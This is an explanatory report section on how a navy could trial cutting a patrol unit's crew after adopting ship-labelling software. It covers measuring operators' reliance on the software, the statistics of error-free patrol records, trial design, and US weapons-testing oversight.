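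Contractors are the hardest group to count. The Space Force estimates that it had about 17,100 in fiscal year 2025, more than its own 15,392 personnel, but it derives the figure from spending and estimated working hours. Its contracts usually don't specify how many people the company will assign. GAO found that a Pentagon directive makes the services responsible for data systems that cover contractors, while a Department of the Air Force instruction makes tracking them optional. The space units' earlier staffing requirements also left out contractors and borrowed staff. A navy can avoid this problem by requiring the company in the trial contract to report hours worked, and by having other units log every day they lend someone.

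### Measuring reliance in the same trial

The small crew may also save time by checking the software less. That is a real saving if the checks were unnecessary, but otherwise the crew is letting errors through. Hours worked can't show which is happening on their own, so the navy has to measure the crew's reliance on the software together with manning.

For each ship the software labels, the system should log the label, whether an operator opened the images, how long they looked, and whether they accepted the label or overrode it. These records are more useful than trust questionnaires, which have predicted behaviour poorly. But a drop in overrides from 50 a week to 20 could mean that the software improved or that operators stopped checking the images.

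To tell the difference, someone has to know which labels were wrong. One way to find out is to check a random sample of the labels that operators accepted unchecked. Suppose operators accept 9,500 labels this way in three months, and a separate team examines 500 of them and finds 5 errors. That suggests about 95 errors in all, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 220.

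Planting known faults in exercises gives a more direct measure. Suppose instructors mislabel 60 ships while the full crew of 100 is using the software, and another 60 after the crew is cut to 70. The full crew catches 54 of the errors and the smaller crew catches 42. Over the same period, checks fall from 2,000 a week to 800. At 15 minutes per check, the reduction amounts to 300 fewer hours of checking a week.

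The small crew caught only 42 faults, compared with the larger crew's 54, so some of the missing checks were probably needed. If it had also caught 54, the navy could reasonably treat those 300 hours as labour saved. Restoring all the missing checks would take the work of just over four people, which would raise the effective total from 96 to about 100 and eliminate the saving. The navy might not need to restore every check, since a course on which labels to doubt could let the crew catch more faults with fewer checks. The navy can test this in the same trial by training half the watch teams and comparing their scores.

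As in training, instructors should vary the faults, tell crews the software's real failure rate and sometimes pause the exercise to ask operators what they saw. Crews are probably more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary night, so both scores are likely to be too high. Comparing them is still informative if the exercises are equally hard.

### What 300 clean missions prove

Suppose the 70-person unit completes its 300 patrols without a serious error, such as letting an armed boat reach a harbour. This is only weak evidence that serious errors are rare. If the crew made one on 1 patrol in 100, the chance of completing all 300 without one would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the navy can therefore rule out error rates above about 1 in 100, but not lower ones.

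A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit. After n patrols with no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the record is about 3/n. If the error rate is r, the chance of a clean record is roughly e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean patrols, or ten years of work for this unit.

Showing that the small crew is no worse than the full crew is even harder. If the full crew made a serious error once in 1,000 patrols and the small crew made one twice as often, the small crew would still have about a 55 percent chance of a year without one. The navy would need about 23,500 patrols with each crew size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. One unit would take about 157 years to complete both sets.

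Planting faults lets instructors test a crew without waiting for rare events. About 60 faults for each crew size give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 70 percent. That calculation assumes each fault is an independent test, so the instructors should spread the faults across many watch teams. If one tired team faces all 60, the result will mostly reflect that team's condition rather than the crew size.

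The 300 patrols also have to resemble the ones the unit will do later. A summer of trouble-free patrols in calm water is weak evidence that the unit will do as well in winter storms or against an enemy who paints a warship to look like a trawler.

### Choosing a comparison

The simplest design compares the unit before and after the cut. If its maintenance backlog grows from 1,000 hours to 1,300 in the first year, the smaller crew may be the cause, but so may a shortage of spare parts or a busier schedule. GAO faced this problem when it audited the Navy's crew cuts.

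Matched units, which are similar but kept their full crews, help with this. Suppose their backlogs grew from 1,000 hours to 1,200 in the same year. The cut then accounts for about 100 of the extra 300 hours, provided both groups' backlogs would have grown equally without it.

A difference in results between a unit with a reduced crew and units with full crews may not be due to crew size. A keen commander is more likely to volunteer for the trial, and may get good results with any crew. If the navy instead picks the unit with the worst record, that unit will probably improve anyway, because part of its bad year was bad luck. The comparison units may also lend people to the reduced-crew unit, which makes the small crew look better and the full crews look worse.

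Choosing the units at random removes the first two problems, but only if there are enough units. With four units, the navy can choose two for the smaller crew in six ways, so even if the two small crews perform worst, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. The probability falls to one in 20 with six units and three small crews, and to one in 70 with eight units and four small crews.

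In a staged introduction, every unit eventually gets the software and the smaller crew, but at different times. For example, eight units could change over in random order, two every six months. Units still waiting serve as the comparison. This design suits military buying, since equipment usually arrives in batches, and commanders may accept it more readily because no unit is permanently excluded.

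In a staged introduction, later units may get better software and learn from the first units' mistakes, so the navy can't easily tell whether a smaller crew has become safer or the product has improved. The comparison group of units still at full strength also shrinks with each stage and is gone after 18 months. Postponed maintenance may take longer than that to cause breakdowns, so the navy would do well to keep two units at full strength for several years.

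### Deciding in advance when to restore the posts

Before the trial starts, the navy should write down which results would make it restore the 30 posts. Afterwards, anyone who backed the software will be able to find a special reason for each bad number. In the invented case, the navy might set these limits:

- average sleep below six hours a day
- an average working week above 74 hours
- a backlog growing more than 10 percent faster than in the comparison units
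- a catch rate below 85 percent for planted faults

The small crew works 76 hours a week and catches 70 percent of the faults. Its backlog grew by 300 hours, 50 percent faster than the comparison units' backlog, which grew by 200. The crew therefore fails at least three of the four tests.

Some measures will cross their limits by chance. If each of the four measures has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter, and they vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. The navy could require the same measure to fail two quarters in a row before acting, which cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1 percent for any given pair of consecutive quarters. It shouldn't wait that long after a serious accident or a collapse in the catch rate.

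GAO reports that since January 2019, US Navy instructions have included triggers for recalculating the crew a ship requires, some tied to dates and others to changed conditions. This is only a partial solution, because recalculating the requirement doesn't ensure that the ship gets the sailors it needs.

For that reason, the navy should keep the 30 posts funded until the trial ends and leave room on the ship for the people to return. According to GAO, a navy settles about 80 percent of a ship's operating and support costs when it sets the requirements and designs the ship. If the designers have already removed the bunks and the trial fails, the navy can't enlarge the crew until a shipyard rebuilds the ship.

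### Who checks the numbers in the United States

An earlier version of the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimates; operational manpower requirements* barred the defense secretary from approving a major weapon programme's development or production without considering a separate estimate of the people the weapon would need. Congress dropped the requirement for a separate estimate in the defense act for fiscal year 2016. A Senate committee had called it "unnecessary and duplicative", according to *Repeal of requirement for stand-alone manpower estimates for major defense acquisition programs*, a copy of the documents on the contracting website Wifcon.

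The requirement remains part of the cost estimate. As of August 2025, the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval* covered "trained manpower to operate, maintain, and support the program", regardless of who pays for it. That wording is broad enough to include shore staff and contractors. The Pentagon's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programmes, must produce or approve the estimate. But the estimate is a forecast, and the section doesn't require anyone to compare it later with the number of people the system actually needed. The section also applies only to the largest programmes.

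According to GAO, a Pentagon directive on manpower requires changes to programmes, missions or functions to come before changes in personnel. A navy following it would change the work before removing people. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, also publishes a guidebook on human systems integration, the practice of planning for operators, maintainers and crew size while designing the equipment. The guidebook replaced an older chapter on manpower planning.

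Operational testing is the best official chance to check a crew size, because troops use the system under realistic conditions. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars major programmes from moving beyond low-rate production until they complete initial operational testing. The Pentagon issued an instruction on such tests in December 2024, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests. Congress created that office in 1983, after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

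In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the testing office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of the office's functions were redundant and hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

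The size of the staff cut depends on the baseline. Military Times reports a drop from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, a cut of 76 percent. The positions listed in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the cut and 30 after, a cut of 66 percent. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45.

The office also cut the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff each had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented problems. They had an interest in saying so, but they also knew the work best. Nobody has yet shown that a particular weapon arrived with a fault that the larger office would have caught.

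The gap is widest for middle-tier programmes, which offer a faster route for building prototypes and getting them to troops. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff feared the services could use this route to avoid required tests. A service could buy an autonomous boat this way without anyone outside the service testing whether the planned crew can run it.

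Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that the defense act of December 2025 moved the Pentagon toward managing weapons in portfolios. Under the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the executives who run these portfolios can now move money and change a system's features to deliver it on time and under budget. Such an executive could quickly pay for the shore staff that a small crew turns out to need. But the executive, like the Navy's shipbuilding offices, gains from a low crew estimate, so the fleet command that would have to find any extra sailors should do the counting.

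Outsiders can check less than before. By the end of July 2026, the testing office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from two members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). POGO, a watchdog group that has posted copies, says the Pentagon described the removal as a security measure. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) notes that the Pentagon expects the cuts to the office to save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes.

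Congress has pushed back somewhat. The December 2025 act requires the secretary to request enough money for the testing office to perform its legal duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December 2026 that is not yet law, has sections on the office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and an alternative route for testing.

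### Urgency and fast software updates

Many officers would object that nobody can run a trial like this in a war, because units need the boats now, the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, and the supplier updates the software before the analysts have finished. The Space Force's experience supports the objection. GAO reports that formal staffing studies there take 6 to 24 months, and that some units had been reorganised or given new missions by the time the results came out.

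Updates also weaken the statistics. If the supplier changes the labelling software after 200 of the 300 clean patrols, only the last 100 are evidence about the current version. By the rule of three, 100 clean patrols are compatible with an error rate as high as 3 in 100.

The navy can field the software quickly and keep the full crew until the trial ends. The unit benefits as soon as people start using the software, and the trial delays only the crew cut. Urgency is a weak argument for cutting the crew early, because a unit at war especially needs spare people when a new machine fails.

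Testing can also be faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, while Pentagon policies for its main buying routes largely left such practices out. Repeated short tests suit fast-changing software better than one long trial, although companies don't face an enemy trying to defeat their products. The Space Force tried a shorter "sprint" staffing study in early 2025, which participants liked. For the patrol unit, instructors could run a fresh set of 60 planted faults after each major update, which would take six hours at ten faults an hour. They would also record which software version each patrol used, so that analysts don't combine results from different versions.

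The objection is strongest when the force has no spare people. A navy that has lost sailors or can't recruit may have to run the unit with 70 people, whatever a trial would find. It can still log hours, checks and errors, and it should record the 30 missing people as a shortage. If it records them as a saving, those posts will lose their funding, and the unit won't get them back when recruits are available again.
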